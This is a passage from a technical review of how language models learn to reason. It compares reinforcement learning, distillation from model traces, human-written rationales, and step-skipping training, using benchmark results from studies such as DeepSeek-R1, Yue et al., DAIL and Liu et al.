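| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

A few thousand examples brought the base model to 59.0% on AIME, far above the 15.6% where R1-Zero had started. This was still 19 points below R1-Zero's final score, a gap DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. The later stages closed the gap on AIME, but R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science. R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming and at following instructions.

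A human style of reasoning may have lowered R1's scores on two of the tests, but the results don't show whether this or another of DeepSeek's changes was responsible. DeepSeek also added about 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning, rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, and trained it to be helpful and harmless.

### New abilities, or old ones used more often?

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 of 100 attempts before training and 60 of 100 afterwards. Its accuracy has improved, but it could already solve the problem. Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, can distinguish this from a new ability. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should solve as many problems as the trained one when both get enough attempts.

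In the maths experiments of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them on every test with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of these tests, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

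They also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during training. These are its scores on competition problems that it did not train on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by about 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4.

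Repetition may explain some of that loss. At 128 problems per step, the model went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, while R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times. Pass@100 also fell when Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human solutions for too long. A model may therefore lose range by training too long on the same problems, whether it learns from human solutions or from rewards.

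Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. Their 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve about 64% of the problems if it had 1,024 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing problems that the base model could guess without reasoning, then reading the traces for the hardest problems that remained. The base model had at least one correct trace for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case,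 and the trained model had one for four of six.

Even careful readers can miss errors in these traces. The paper presents one of the base model's traces as correct even though it contains two arithmetic errors. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation, but it adds the four ownership totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, so the model reaches the right answer, 73. Its method was suitable, but the trace is invalid. The programming results show the same pattern and are better evidence, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

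Yue and colleagues suggest that what the base model tends to write limits what reinforcement learning can find. Language offers far more possible moves than Go, and a response that strays far from the base model's usual output is usually nonsense and earns no reward. Training therefore mostly strengthens what the model already does. Copying a stronger model avoids this problem. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, so a network of that size can do more than the base model could.

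*ProRL* (2025) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can make new problems solvable if developers run it long enough and control it carefully. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result. Their largest model was about a twentieth the size of R1-Zero, and the run in the table above had fewer than a twentieth as many steps. *DeepSeek-R1* does not settle this for larger models, because it reports that R1 solves 90.0% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts but gives no matching figure for the base model.

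More recently, Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across the models and three maths tests. This supports the view that such training does little to widen the range of problems small models can solve, though the loss was much smaller than in the longest run by Yue and colleagues.

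Cai and colleagues then added a small number of reasoning traces from a teacher model. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and chose 20 problems near the edge of its ability. The model had solved half of these only after more than 32 attempts and had not solved the other half at all. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the teacher's traces for these 20 problems, then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models.

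In this experiment, a few examples widened a model's range when reinforcement learning alone did not. The main comparison doesn't include a version trained only on the teacher's traces, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the traces and how much from the reinforcement learning that followed. It also doesn't show whether solutions written by people would have worked as well.

The dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues note that even sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so the base model's range depends on how many attempts it gets. A solution that turns up once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. For that person, a model that now finds it most of the time has gained a new ability, even if its pass@1000 has not changed.

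### Accuracy, cost and length

R1-Zero shows that a large pretrained model can become much more accurate without human rationales, at least where a program can check the answers. A smaller model, however, did better when it was trained on prepared examples than when it learned by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model reached 72.6% after fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared for R1, most of them reasoning traces written by a model.

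Training without human-written rationales avoids the expense of collecting them but adds others. DeepSeek estimates that renting the computing for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have cost about $202,000, not counting the pretraining of the base model. The training also needed tens of thousands of questions with answers that a program could check, including 26,000 in maths.

R1's higher accuracy came with much longer reasoning. On a set of problems from 2024 maths competitions, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o, a conventional model from OpenAI, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. R1's extra text was not simply wasted, because taking a vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens in total than R1 and barely improved GPT-4o's score. But DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero took no account of length, so the model had no incentive to reach a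 correct answer in fewer tokens.

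## Do models learn less from people's written solutions than from other models' traces?

On competition maths, a model trained to imitate skilled people's solutions did far worse than the same model trained to imitate another model's traces. On two finance tasks, however, human rationales worked better for training. Expert solutions were also more useful when researchers had a model rewrite them or used them only as hints. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how people write solutions.

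### Fifty problems, solved by people and by a model

The maths comparison comes from *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025). The team, led from the chip company Nvidia, took 50 problems from an online forum for competition maths. Most were between AIME and the harder US olympiad in difficulty. One was to find every whole-number solution of $x^2 + 2y^2 = z^2$. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, on different sets of solutions to these problems.

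Volunteers wrote the human solutions. All had competed in maths and were now college students, professors and engineers. The model traces came from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, which attempted each problem 512 times. For each problem, the researchers kept one attempt that reached the correct answer and was roughly as long as the human solutions.

The human solutions went through four versions, which Nvidia released as a dataset called Nemotron-Math-HumanReasoning:

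1. The volunteers wrote down their thinking in great detail. The researchers told them not to imitate reasoning models.
2. They divided each solution into labelled phases, such as "Let's restate the problem", "But wait..." for a mistake or obstacle, and "Let's try another approach".
3. They added a phase that tries special cases or much simpler versions of the problem, as a teacher might suggest to a student.
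4. They put the steps in the order in which a solver might discover them. A finished proof may announce that a triangle is equilateral and then justify it. The new version would find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then draw the conclusion.

Du and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on 256 problems from AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Each model made 64 attempts per problem. The table gives pass@1 and the accuracy of a majority vote over all 64.

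| 50 training examples | Average length in tokens | Pass@1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 2,679 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| Human, version 2 | 2,840 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
| Human, version 3 | 3,088 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
| Human, version 4 | 3,171 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview traces | 3,444 | 19.29% | 33.59% |

The QwQ traces led to a pass@1 more than three times that of the best human-written version. With only 20 of these traces, the model reached 17.10%, compared with 11.72% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a conventional model more than twice its size.

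None of the revisions raised the score. They may not have lowered it either, since the 1.6-point difference between versions 1 and 3 is about four problems out of 256. For all four versions, the majority vote was much more accurate than a single attempt. After training on version 1, for example, the model gave the right answer more often than any other answer on 39 problems, even though only about one attempt in 18 was correct overall.

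Phrases such as "but wait" made little difference. Version 2 added them to the human solutions without any benefit. When Du and colleagues removed the ten most common such phrases from the QwQ traces, pass@1 stayed almost the same, at 18.70%.

Text written by a model doesn't necessarily teach reasoning well either. Du and colleagues also prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model, to solve the 50 problems while thinking aloud and doubting itself. They collected thousands of correct solutions, but a model fine-tuned on them scored only about 12%. Having Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct add self-checks to the solutions didn't help, and the researchers judged the added reflection superficial.

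### Limits of the comparison

Fifty solutions are too few to show a strict ceiling. Training also went through the same 50 texts 50 times, and that much repetition may do less harm when the texts resemble each other, as the QwQ traces did.

The human solutions varied more because several people wrote them. Du and colleagues think this inconsistency partly explains the low scores. When they had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct edit version 4, pass@1 rose from 4.47% to 7.82% with written instructions alone, and to 10.03% with instructions plus examples of QwQ's reasoning. They attribute the gains to more consistent structure, but the second set of edits also cut the average length from 3,171 tokens to 1,367, so consistency is not the only possible cause. Solutions by one person would be a better test.

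The teacher and the student also belong to the same model family, Qwen, so QwQ's wording may have been easier for the student to learn than wording from people or other models. Du and colleagues did not test a teacher from another family. They repeated the QwQ experiment with Qwen students of 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and neither clearly beat the 72-billion-parameter conventional model. Good traces may therefore work only for a student that is already fairly capable.

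### Why a finished solution is hard to imitate

People usually write a solution after they have solved the problem, so they leave out the approaches that failed and may present a key idea long before a reader could see why it is needed. A model trained on such text therefore gets few examples of what to do after a wrong choice.

Version 4 of the human solutions was meant to restore the order of discovery, but people may not know how they found an answer. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people gave mistaken accounts of their own thinking. In one, by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Many thought of swinging a cord soon after Maier had set one in motion as he walked past, but most did not mention this when they explained how they got the idea. A volunteer who reconstructs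 the path to a proof may likewise write down a plausible path instead of the real one. This could be one reason version 4 did no better, though Du and colleagues did not test it.

People also skip steps that a reader can fill in. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) calls these omissions *didactic shortcuts*. An expert might write "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and give the result, leaving the reader to do the algebra on paper. A model that imitates the sentence learns to write a result right after naming the method, without the working it may need to get the result right.

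A human solution may also be unlike anything the model would write. Improbable tokens add much more to the loss than probable ones, so much of what the model learns can be unfamiliar phrasing. Mendes and colleagues argue that training on such solutions is especially harmful for a model that has already learned to reason through reinforcement learning, because copying short expert solutions trains it to cut its own reasoning short.

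### Tasks where human rationales worked better

Pang and colleagues found the opposite ranking on two finance tasks. The first, described earlier, is deciding whether two figures in company reports state the same fact. The second is sorting bank transactions into 62 categories by purpose. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 rationales from different sources and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

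| Fine-tuning examples | Matching figures | Classifying transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human rationales | 82.3 | 87.2 |
| 1,000 traces from a reasoning model | 79.4 | 85.6 |
| 1,000 model-written rationales that follow a set procedure | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| 10,000 human rationales | 83.2 | not tested |

Human rationales beat the reasoning model's traces by 2.9 points on one task and 1.6 on the other. The reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, was from the same family as the student, so a shared family does not guarantee that a model's traces are better training data. Pang and colleagues attribute the gap to the wordiness of those traces, but they also limited outputs to 1,024 tokens, which probably put long traces at a disadvantage.

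The tasks are also very different from competition maths. Every pair of figures calls for the same four steps: find each figure in its text, work out what it refers to, match names that mean the same thing, and decide whether the facts agree. Because this one approach always works, a model has little to learn from a trace that explores several.

Pang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on human rationales before reinforcement learning improves results, a version of the comparison missing from DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero. On the figure-matching task, reinforcement learning alone reached an average F1 of 74.3 across two kinds of document. Fine-tuning on 10,000 human rationales beforehand raised this to 78.4. The rationales therefore helped on this task, although the result may not carry over to problems that need a different approach each time.

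The individual rationales mattered less than the procedure they followed. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 introduce errors into a quarter of the 1,000 human rationales while keeping the procedure's four steps. After reinforcement learning, the average F1 was 77.7 with the altered set and 77.2 with the original.

This led them to a method called PARO, whose results are in the third row of the table. They prompted Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking with a description of the steps and two human-written examples, and had it write the 1,000 rationales. They withheld the correct answers so that the model could not work backward from them. These rationales worked better than the same model's ordinary traces and about as well as ten times as many human-written rationales. People still supplied the steps, but with short instructions and two examples instead of thousands of written rationales.

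### Rewriting expert solutions in the model's own style

PARO relies on using the same procedure for every case, and competition maths has no such procedure. For harder and more varied problems, Mendes and colleagues developed *Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning* (DAIL). The student model expands each expert solution into a trace in its own style, then trains on that trace in a way that discourages unjustified jumps.

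DAIL expands a solution using two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student sees only the problem. The teacher also sees the expert solution and is instructed to derive every result and to write as if solving the problem for the first time. In one geometry problem, the expert solution assumes without proof that an angle is acute, and the expanded trace includes the missing argument.

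For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional model, the teacher can write the whole trace. This works less well for reasoning models such as Qwen3. Their traces keep mentioning the expert solution, and they check their work less because the solution guides them past any difficulty. For these models, the two copies write the trace together:

1. The student proposes the next token without seeing the expert solution.
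2. The teacher, which can see it, calculates how probable that token is.
3. If the probability is at least 0.8, the student's token stays. Otherwise, the teacher chooses the token.
4. The process repeats for the next token.

The trace therefore stays close to what the student would write, but the teacher keeps it on the expert's path.

Expansion creates a new problem because the teacher already has the conclusion it must reach and can get there through invalid steps. In one trace, it derived a result with an irrational part, then ignored that part to reach the correct answer. Mendes and colleagues call this a *rationalization shortcut*. STaR's rationalization step carries the same risk.

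To discourage such shortcuts, DAIL adds a third copy of the model as a bad example. This copy, the *negative reference*, sees the final answer and a list of numbers or expressions from the expert solution, but none of the reasoning that connects them. It is therefore likely to jump from one result to the next. (For proof problems, the prompt omits the final answer.)

Training then pulls the student towards the teacher and pushes it slightly away from the negative reference. Let $p_S$, $p_T$ and $p_N$ be the probabilities that the student, the teacher and the negative reference give to the next token. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier, the loss for one trace is

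$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) - \gamma \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_N) \right]$$

The sum runs over all positions $t$ in the trace, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. Mendes and colleagues use 0.1.

For example, suppose the next token either begins a derivation or jumps to a known result. The teacher gives each option 50%, while the negative reference gives the jump 90%. The loss is lowest when

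$$p_S \propto \left(\frac{p_T}{p_N^{\,\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

which works out at about 56% for the derivation and 44% for the jump. The change at any one token is small, but it applies throughout the trace. Where the teacher and the negative reference agree, the push has little effect.

### What DAIL gained

Mendes and colleagues built two training sets. One has 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts, with solutions from a community website. The other has 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. Proof problems have no final answer for a program to check, so ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not work on them.

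The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on the 417 AIME problems. The reinforcement learning column is for the same model trained on the same problems with group relative policy optimization.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 with DAIL | Pass@128 before | Pass@128 with reinforcement learning | Pass@128 with DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
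| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 32.8% | 37.8% |

DAIL raised pass@128 by 4 to 12 points but left pass@1 about the same or slightly lower. Yue and colleagues found the reverse with reinforcement learning. Lucky guesses may explain some of the AIME gain, but they are less likely on BeyondAIME, where answers have no upper limit.

After fine-tuning directly on the expert solutions, the model did very well on the 417 training problems but worse than the untrained model on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised solutions without learning methods it could reuse. Training with STaR's rationalization also made the model worse. The model wrote those rationales itself, guided only by the final answer, and the problems were too hard for it to construct a sound argument. So imitating rationales can do harm whether a person or a model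 wrote them.

Mendes and colleagues also tested parts of DAIL separately on BeyondAIME. The untrained model had a pass@128 of 41.0%. Pulling the student towards the teacher, without pushing it away from the negative reference, raised this to 44.0%, and the full method raised it to 46.0%. More of the gain came from learning from the expanded traces than from the penalty on shortcuts. But BeyondAIME has only 100 problems, so the penalty's contribution amounts to two problems.

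DAIL also let reasoning models do about as well with fewer tokens. Mendes and colleagues cut off the models' reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and then asked for a final answer. With half as many tokens, Qwen3 models trained on the 669 proofs did roughly as well as the same models without that training. The effect was similar for a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. With 1,024 tokens, its score on BeyondAIME rose from 15% to 29% after DAIL, close to the 31% it had reached with 2,048 tokens before DAIL.

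Mendes and colleagues attribute the savings to the directness of expert solutions, which may teach a model to avoid circular reasoning. But full traces from these models can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the researchers cut each training trace off after 256 tokens for this reason. The models practised only the opening of a solution. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the experts' methods from the effect of training on short openings.

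DAIL also depends on a student model that can fill in what the expert left out. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at maths, gained nothing. Its pass@128 on BeyondAIME stayed at 24.0%, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%.

### Solutions as hints

A model can also use a written solution during reinforcement learning without copying it in full. This helps with problems so hard that the model never solves them on its own and so gets no reward. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, show the model the beginning of a solution and reward it for finishing correctly. When the model succeeds often enough on a problem, they reveal less of the solution next time.

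To see why this helps, suppose a solution has 16 steps and the model gets each right half the time. It completes the whole solution in one attempt out of $2^{16}$, or 65,536. If it is given the first 15 steps, half its attempts succeed. Once it has learned the last step, it can practise the last two, and so on back to the beginning.

Amani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 16 steps, each depending on the result of the one before. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, 1,024 worked examples. Supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to format its answers but not to get them right. With partial solutions, it learned the task in fewer than 700 training steps. A program can generate the solutions to such a task, so the experiment shows the value of partial solutions in general, not of human-written ones in particular. Amani and colleagues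 also report gains on maths tests for base models, but none for instruction-tuned models.

Hints can still mislead a model if the solutions they come from contain mistakes. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) address this in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* by checking the solution the model writes with a hint. When the model fails a problem, they show it part of a reference solution and ask it to write a complete one. They keep the new solution only if it earns a higher reward than every attempt without the hint, and then train the model to produce it from the problem alone.

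They tested the method in a simulation where the reference solutions were always wrong about three of eight kinds of difficult decision. Each hard problem involved four difficult decisions, so most references contained at least one error. The methods scored very differently on new hard problems:

- Reinforcement learning without hints solved none of them.
- Reinforcement learning combined with copying the references reached 12.8%, because the model learned their errors too.
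- Training with the full reference always visible reached about 1%, the level of chance. The model had learned to read off the answer, which it could not do once the reference was gone.
- Checked hints that adjusted to the model's progress reached 99.5%.

In the last result, a model learned from flawed teachers without picking up their flaws. This depends on a reliable way to check answers, which the simulation provides but many real tasks lack. On real maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% across four tests with this method, compared with 19.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

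### Learning from what experts do

Some experts, such as a program that solves poker positions, give the best action but no reasons in words for a model to copy. In *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the student model supplies the reasons. It receives a position and a summary of the expert's choice, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight possible explanations.

Yang and colleagues keep an explanation only if it makes the student more likely to choose as the expert did. For a position $s$, an expert action $a$ and an explanation $z$, they calculate

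$$\Delta = \log p(a \mid s, z) - \log p(a \mid s)$$

The last term uses reasoning the student produces without knowing the expert's choice. If the student would choose the expert's action 20% of the time by itself and 60% after reading the explanation, then $\Delta = \log 3$, about 1.1. The student trains on the two explanations with the highest positive $\Delta$, each followed by the expert's action. The process then repeats with the improved student.

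In Flop Hold'em, a simplified form of poker with around a billion possible decision points, a student trained this way beat one that had copied the same expert's actions without explanations. It won by an average of 0.06 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with a standard error of 0.013. In a smaller poker game, choosing explanations at random gave worse results than choosing them by $\Delta$.

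The method could in principle apply to people whose skill is easier to observe than to explain, such as a chess grandmaster whose moves are on record. Yang and colleagues tested it only with game-solving programs and, for a robotics task, with successful runs by language models. They also started the student off with explanations written by a stronger language model, so the student did not learn to explain from actions alone.

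### Human knowledge or the written form?

Du and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 50 QwQ traces that ended in wrong answers. It scored 21.21%, slightly above the 19.29% from traces with correct answers, whereas the volunteers' correct solutions led to about 5%. This suggests that missing knowledge was not the problem with the volunteers' solutions. With so few examples, the model was probably learning how to approach a problem rather than new maths, and the human texts conveyed that approach badly.

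Human solutions can also contain knowledge that a model's own traces lack. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) used them to repair a reasoning model's failed attempts at competition problems. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each attempt with a human-written solution. When an attempt stalled, Gemini cut it back to the last useful paragraph and added a hint in the reasoning model's own style. The hints ranged from naming the next goal to working out the step where the reasoning model was stuck.

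They then fine-tuned a smaller model on the repaired traces. It scored 64.4% on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, compared with 60.6% after training on the reasoning model's unaided traces. Training on only the unaided traces with correct answers gave 59.9%, so removing failures does not explain the gain. The gain depended on careful filtering, since the score was only 61.5% before the researchers removed 121 faulty traces. Some of it may have come from Gemini's own ability. Repeating the experiment without the human solutions would show how much they contributed.

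The repaired traces are also evidence against a simple version of the argument that models learn less from unfamiliar text. A reasoning model's base version assigned lower probability to the traces with hints than to the unaided ones (median loss per token of 0.38 versus 0.25), yet the student learned more from the dataset that included them. Text that is somewhat surprising to a model can therefore still be good training material, perhaps because the model has something to learn from the surprising parts.

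Mendes and colleagues compared human and model sources more directly by training Qwen on traces from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model, with as many tokens per example as DAIL had used. With a limit of 512 tokens at test time, pass@128 was 18% with DAIL and 15% with the larger model's traces. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it was 49% with DAIL and 55% with the larger model's traces. DAIL's expanded human solutions were thus competitive with a strong teacher's traces, though somewhat worse at the higher token limit.

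The written form of human solutions explains much of the shortfall in these maths experiments. The experiments do not rule out a limit from human knowledge, because DAIL and the repaired traces both rely on problems that people had already solved. In Go, the written form could not have been the problem. Silver and colleagues trained a network on experts' moves, with no prose to imitate and no omitted steps to fill in, yet AlphaGo Zero still overtook that network.

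## Can a model learn to solve problems in fewer steps than its examples show?

A model can learn to leave out steps that all its training solutions include, and on some simple tasks this also makes it more accurate. But shorter examples are not always better to learn from. In one experiment, small models learned to find the route with the lowest total weight through a network better from long, roundabout traces than from the most efficient ones.

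### How people learn to skip steps

Beginners usually work through every step of a procedure, while people with practice skip some. Blessing and Anderson (1996) studied this change in *How People Learn to Skip Steps*. They used a form of algebra in which unfamiliar symbols replace the usual variables and operators, so even people who know algebra start as beginners.

A step missing from a written solution may still happen in the writer's head, or the writer may no longer need it. Delaney, Reder and colleagues note in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* (1998) that people often get faster at arithmetic by adopting a strategy with fewer intermediate steps, and that many of these strategies replace calculation with memory. Someone who used to add 12 four times may now remember that 4 × 12 is 48.

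With practice, learners who think aloud also stop mentioning the worked examples they started from (Blessing and Anderson, cited in Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997). Some researchers take this as evidence that learners move from copying examples to following rules.

People skip steps to save time and effort, but fine-tuning doesn't reward a model for skipping them. The loss goes down when the model reproduces every step in the example, including steps it doesn't need. For a model to skip steps, its training has to encourage skipping in some other way.

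### Training a model to use fewer steps

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, did this by stating the number of steps in the question. One of their problems is to solve $A \times B \times x \times C - D/F = 0$ for $x$. The full solution has four steps:

1. $A \times B \times x \times C = D/F$
2. $A \times B \times x = D/F/C$
3. $B \times x = D/F/C/A$
4. $x = D/F/C/A/B$

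In the two-step solution, the first line stays the same and the second gives the final result, dividing by $C$, $A$ and $B$ all at once.

The training resembles STaR, with a limit on length added:

1. Fine-tune a model on full solutions, with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps" after each question.
2. Ask the model to solve the training problems again in one or two fewer steps.
3. Keep the solutions that are correct and meet the new limit.
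4. Mix them with the full solutions, train on the mixture, and return to the second step.

Liu and colleagues ran five rounds. They then trained a separate model on the resulting mixture without stating the number of steps, because in real use nobody knows in advance how many steps a problem needs.

They tested the method on algebra disguised with unfamiliar symbols, as in Blessing and Anderson's study, on adding numbers digit by digit, and on working out which way someone faces after a series of turns. Computer scripts generated the solutions, so these experiments test whether a model can use fewer steps than its examples, but not how it learns from human writing.

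The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The "before" results are from the model trained only on full solutions, and the "after" results are from the model after the five rounds. The first row for each task covers problems like those in training.

| Test problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, up to 7 variables | 99.87% | 99.80% | 3.19 | 2.43 |
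| Algebra, 8 or 9 variables | 85.91% | 90.67% | 4.79 | 4.05 |
| Algebra, 10 to 14 variables | 7.94% | 8.10% | 11.57 | 10.92 |
| Addition, up to 3 digits | 100% | 99.17% | 2.86 | 1.46 |
| Addition, one number with 4 to 7 digits | 0.06% | 13.97% | 3.25 | 1.49 |
| Addition, both numbers with 4 to 7 digits | 0.00% | 4.75% | 3.69 | 2.06 |
| Directions, up to 10 turns | 100% | 100% | 7.01 | 6.45 |
| Directions, 11 to 20 turns | 90.00% | 89.33% | 15.77 | 14.87 |
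| Directions, 21 to 30 turns | 42.00% | 51.80% | 19.39 | 19.49 |

On familiar problems, the model used fewer steps with almost no loss of accuracy. On algebra with 8 or 9 variables, it used 15% fewer steps and its accuracy rose by almost 5 percentage points. More training alone doesn't explain the gains, because when Liu and colleagues instead gave the model extra passes through the full solutions, its accuracy on the longer additions stayed at 0%.

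In one example, a digit-by-digit solution to 3909 + 641 lost track of the digits and gave 1031. A shorter solution added 9 and 1, then added 90, 64 and the carried 1 in one step, and correctly got 4550. Fewer steps leave fewer chances to lose track, provided the model can do each larger step reliably. The model often couldn't, since it still got about 86% of these additions wrong.

A low step count can also be a sign of failure. Adding numbers with four to seven digits one digit at a time takes at least four steps, but before the five rounds the model averaged 3.25 steps. It had trained on numbers with up to three digits and stopped too early.

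The gain on the longest direction problems needs a different explanation, because accuracy rose by almost 10 points while the number of steps stayed the same. Accuracy on these problems also varied by several points between training runs. The short solutions may have helped by showing the model more than one way to solve a problem.

Another test fits that explanation. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on full solutions to all three tasks. They trained a second copy on the same solutions plus short ones for addition and directions. The second copy was 56.9% accurate on algebra with 8 or 9 variables, compared with 44.5% for the first, although its algebra solutions were no shorter. It also trained on more examples in total, which may explain some of the difference.

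### Hand-made examples of skipping

The loop needs some correct short solutions to start from. In algebra, the model produced a few without help. When the researchers asked it to use one fewer step, 8.14% of its answers were correct. By the end of training, more than 90% of its shortened solutions were correct.

On the other two tasks, Llama 2 almost never kept to the lower number of steps, so Liu and colleagues made examples that skipped steps for it. For addition, they merged two single-digit steps into one two-digit step. For directions, they removed neighbouring turns that cancel out, such as a right followed by a left. They warn that such examples may introduce human biases that limit how the model explores step skipping.

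Their results for phi-3-mini somewhat support this warning. It could learn to skip steps in addition without hand-made examples, so they trained it with and without them. With the examples, it averaged 2.59 steps on the hardest additions instead of 5.29, but its accuracy was 14.98% instead of 25.06%. The examples may have taught it to take steps too large for it to do reliably. The evidence is thin because each figure is an average over three training runs that differed by several points.

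Searchformer, a planning model from 2024, is a related attempt to improve on the examples. Its developers trained it on records of the A* search algorithm, then trained it further, aiming for traces shorter than the algorithm's own.

### When longer traces are easier to learn from

Full solutions remained useful even after the model could skip steps. When Liu and colleagues trained phi-3-mini on the short algebra solutions alone, it solved 7.86% of the hardest problems, compared with 11.13% when they mixed in the full solutions.

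Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, found a stronger case for long traces. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find a route through points arranged in layers. Each link from one layer to the next has a number, and the best route is the one whose links have the smallest total.

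For example, suppose the route goes from S to T. The first link goes to A, at a cost of 3, or to B, at a cost of 1. From A to C costs 1, from B to C costs 2, and from C to T costs 1. One way to solve this is to go layer by layer, keeping the cheapest route to each point. This is called *dynamic programming*. Another is *depth-first search*, which follows one route to the end before going back to try others. The two traces might look like this, with the total cost so far in brackets:

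| Step | Layer by layer | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S–A (3) | S–A (3) |
| 2 | S–B (1) | S–A–C (4) |
| 3 | S–A–C (4) | S–A–C–T (5) |
| 4 | S–B–C (3) | S–B (1) |
| 5 | S–B–C–T (4) | S–B–C (3) |
| 6 | | S–B–C–T (4) |

Both methods find the route with a total weight of 4. The depth-first trace is longer because it reaches C by the higher-weight route first and has to work out the rest again when it finds a lower-weight one. In the experiment, which used larger networks, the depth-first traces averaged 58 steps, about 75% more than the layer-by-layer traces, which averaged 33.

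Alberghi and colleagues trained each model on the same number of tokens. The model trained on depth-first traces did better on new problems, although its longer traces meant that it trained on about a third fewer networks. The gap was larger when both models trained on about 200,000 networks.

Length alone did not explain this. Repeating each step of the layer-by-layer traces immediately after itself made them longer than the depth-first ones, at 65 steps, but the model trained on them did slightly worse than the one trained on the originals. Traces that explored the network in random order averaged 43 steps and gave worse results than either method.

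The researchers' explanation is that depth-first traces are easier to predict. They measured *next-token confidence*, the average probability a model gives to the tokens it writes, and found it was highest for the depth-first model and lowest for the random-order one. A depth-first step usually extends the route on the line above, as when S–A–C becomes S–A–C–T. A layer-by-layer trace often switches to a different route, so the previous line is less help in predicting the next one.

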